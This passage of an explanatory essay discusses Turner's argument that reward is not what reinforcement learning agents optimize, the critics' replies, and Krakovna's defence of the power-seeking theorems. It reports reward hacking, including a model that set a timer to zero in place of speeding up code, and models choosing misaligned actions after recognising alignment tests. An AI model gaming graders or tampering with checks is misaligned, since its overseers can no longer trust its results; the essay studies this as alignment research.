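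The third reason made him withdraw part of his original argument. He had assumed that an agent would develop other goals before it knew enough to seek reward. That may be true of a robot that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has learned about reward from text before it receives any. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. For his prediction to fail, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied situations and try to influence the reward signal.

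Research on newer models gives some support to both sides. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model seemed to reason about the grader, the reward or something similar in almost every environment the researchers had looked at. The model often correctly recognized a test of its alignment and still chose the misaligned action. This fits poorly with the idea that reward shapes a network without ever becoming something it thinks about. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned a wide range of tricks and only a "light drive" to prefer them to honest attempts. Its misbehaviour generalized very little beyond seeking success or reward when these were fairly easy to get.

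Turner warns that a model's written reasoning can't settle what motivates it. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward, might want it for some other purpose, or might just mean that it wants to do well. OpenAI designed a test to separate some motives by their effect on behaviour. Its researchers train a model on invented documents saying that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, while another authority (the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law) prefers a different way. The model can't satisfy both, so its code shows which one it favours. This test can't fully settle Turner's question either, because even a model that always sided with the grader might care about the grader's approval and not about the number that training uses.

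### Has Turner over-corrected?

Some critics think Turner's claim about reward is too broad. One pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which searches possible continuations and uses a network to evaluate the resulting positions. With enough search, the program reaches actual wins and losses, and errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead if that makes victory safer, because only winning earns reward. The critic concluded that the system optimizes reward.

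Turner replied that AlphaZero was still extremely good without the search, so most of its skill came from what the network had learned. The critic is right about unlimited search, but AlphaZero's search can use the rules for winning, while a language model working on someone's code usually can't access its reward function. Turner had also added a note in September 2023 limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment.

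Another commenter agreed that people had confused "optimized for reward" with "optimal for reward", but warned of the opposite mistake. Someone who thinks of training only as strengthening certain actions may conclude that it can never produce an agent that plans, much as some people concluded that predicting the next word could never produce intelligence. This criticism is the more important one, because we can work out from the update formula how each reward changes a network, but not what the network will be like after millions of changes.

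Commenters on Turner's December 2025 post raised practical problems with his distinction. One argued that OpenAI's o3 really does want to "solve the task", including in ways nobody rewarded, and that its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another said the difference hardly matters once a model is in use, since there is usually no reward signal to seize. The boundary can also be unclear. One model was supposed to make a program run faster but instead changed the timer to show zero, and commenters disagreed about whether it had attacked the reward itself or only one of the reward's inputs.

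These critics have a point about predicting power-seeking, because an agent whose goal is to pass a check and an agent whose goal is the reward for passing it can both gain from access to the checker. Turner's distinction matters more to developers deciding what to protect. If an agent's goal is the reward signal itself, they have a reason to secure the system that computes it.

### What Krakovna and the co-authors say

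In 2022, Turner said he wished he had stopped sooner. Krakovna asked why, since she thought a better understanding of power-seeking was useful. He replied that he found it implausible that someone would look back and say alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. She found it plausible, because researchers might use his definitions to build systems without power-seeking incentives, or with incentives limited to a safe set of options.

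Krakovna also valued the work as an explanation. She often referred DeepMind colleagues to the 2021 paper, especially those working on reinforcement learning, and found that a formal paper from a leading machine-learning conference persuaded them better than Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*. She hoped this would help convince the field that alignment is hard.

Krakovna defended the conclusion of her 2023 theorem with Kramár against Turner's criticism, but conceded that its main assumption was strong. Her research has moved closer to trained systems, and her 2024 work on whether shutdown behaviour carries over to similar environments doesn't involve counting goals.

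Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, retracted his argument about simpler goals but still expected similar results to hold in practice. Tadepalli and Kramár do not appear to have published reassessments.

Krakovna's case for the paper as an introduction is reasonable if readers learn from it that an environment can make the same action useful for many goals. But reinforcement learning researchers are used to saying that agents maximize reward, so they may be the readers most likely to mistake the theorems for a forecast of what training produces. Turner considered retracting the paper because of that misunderstanding.
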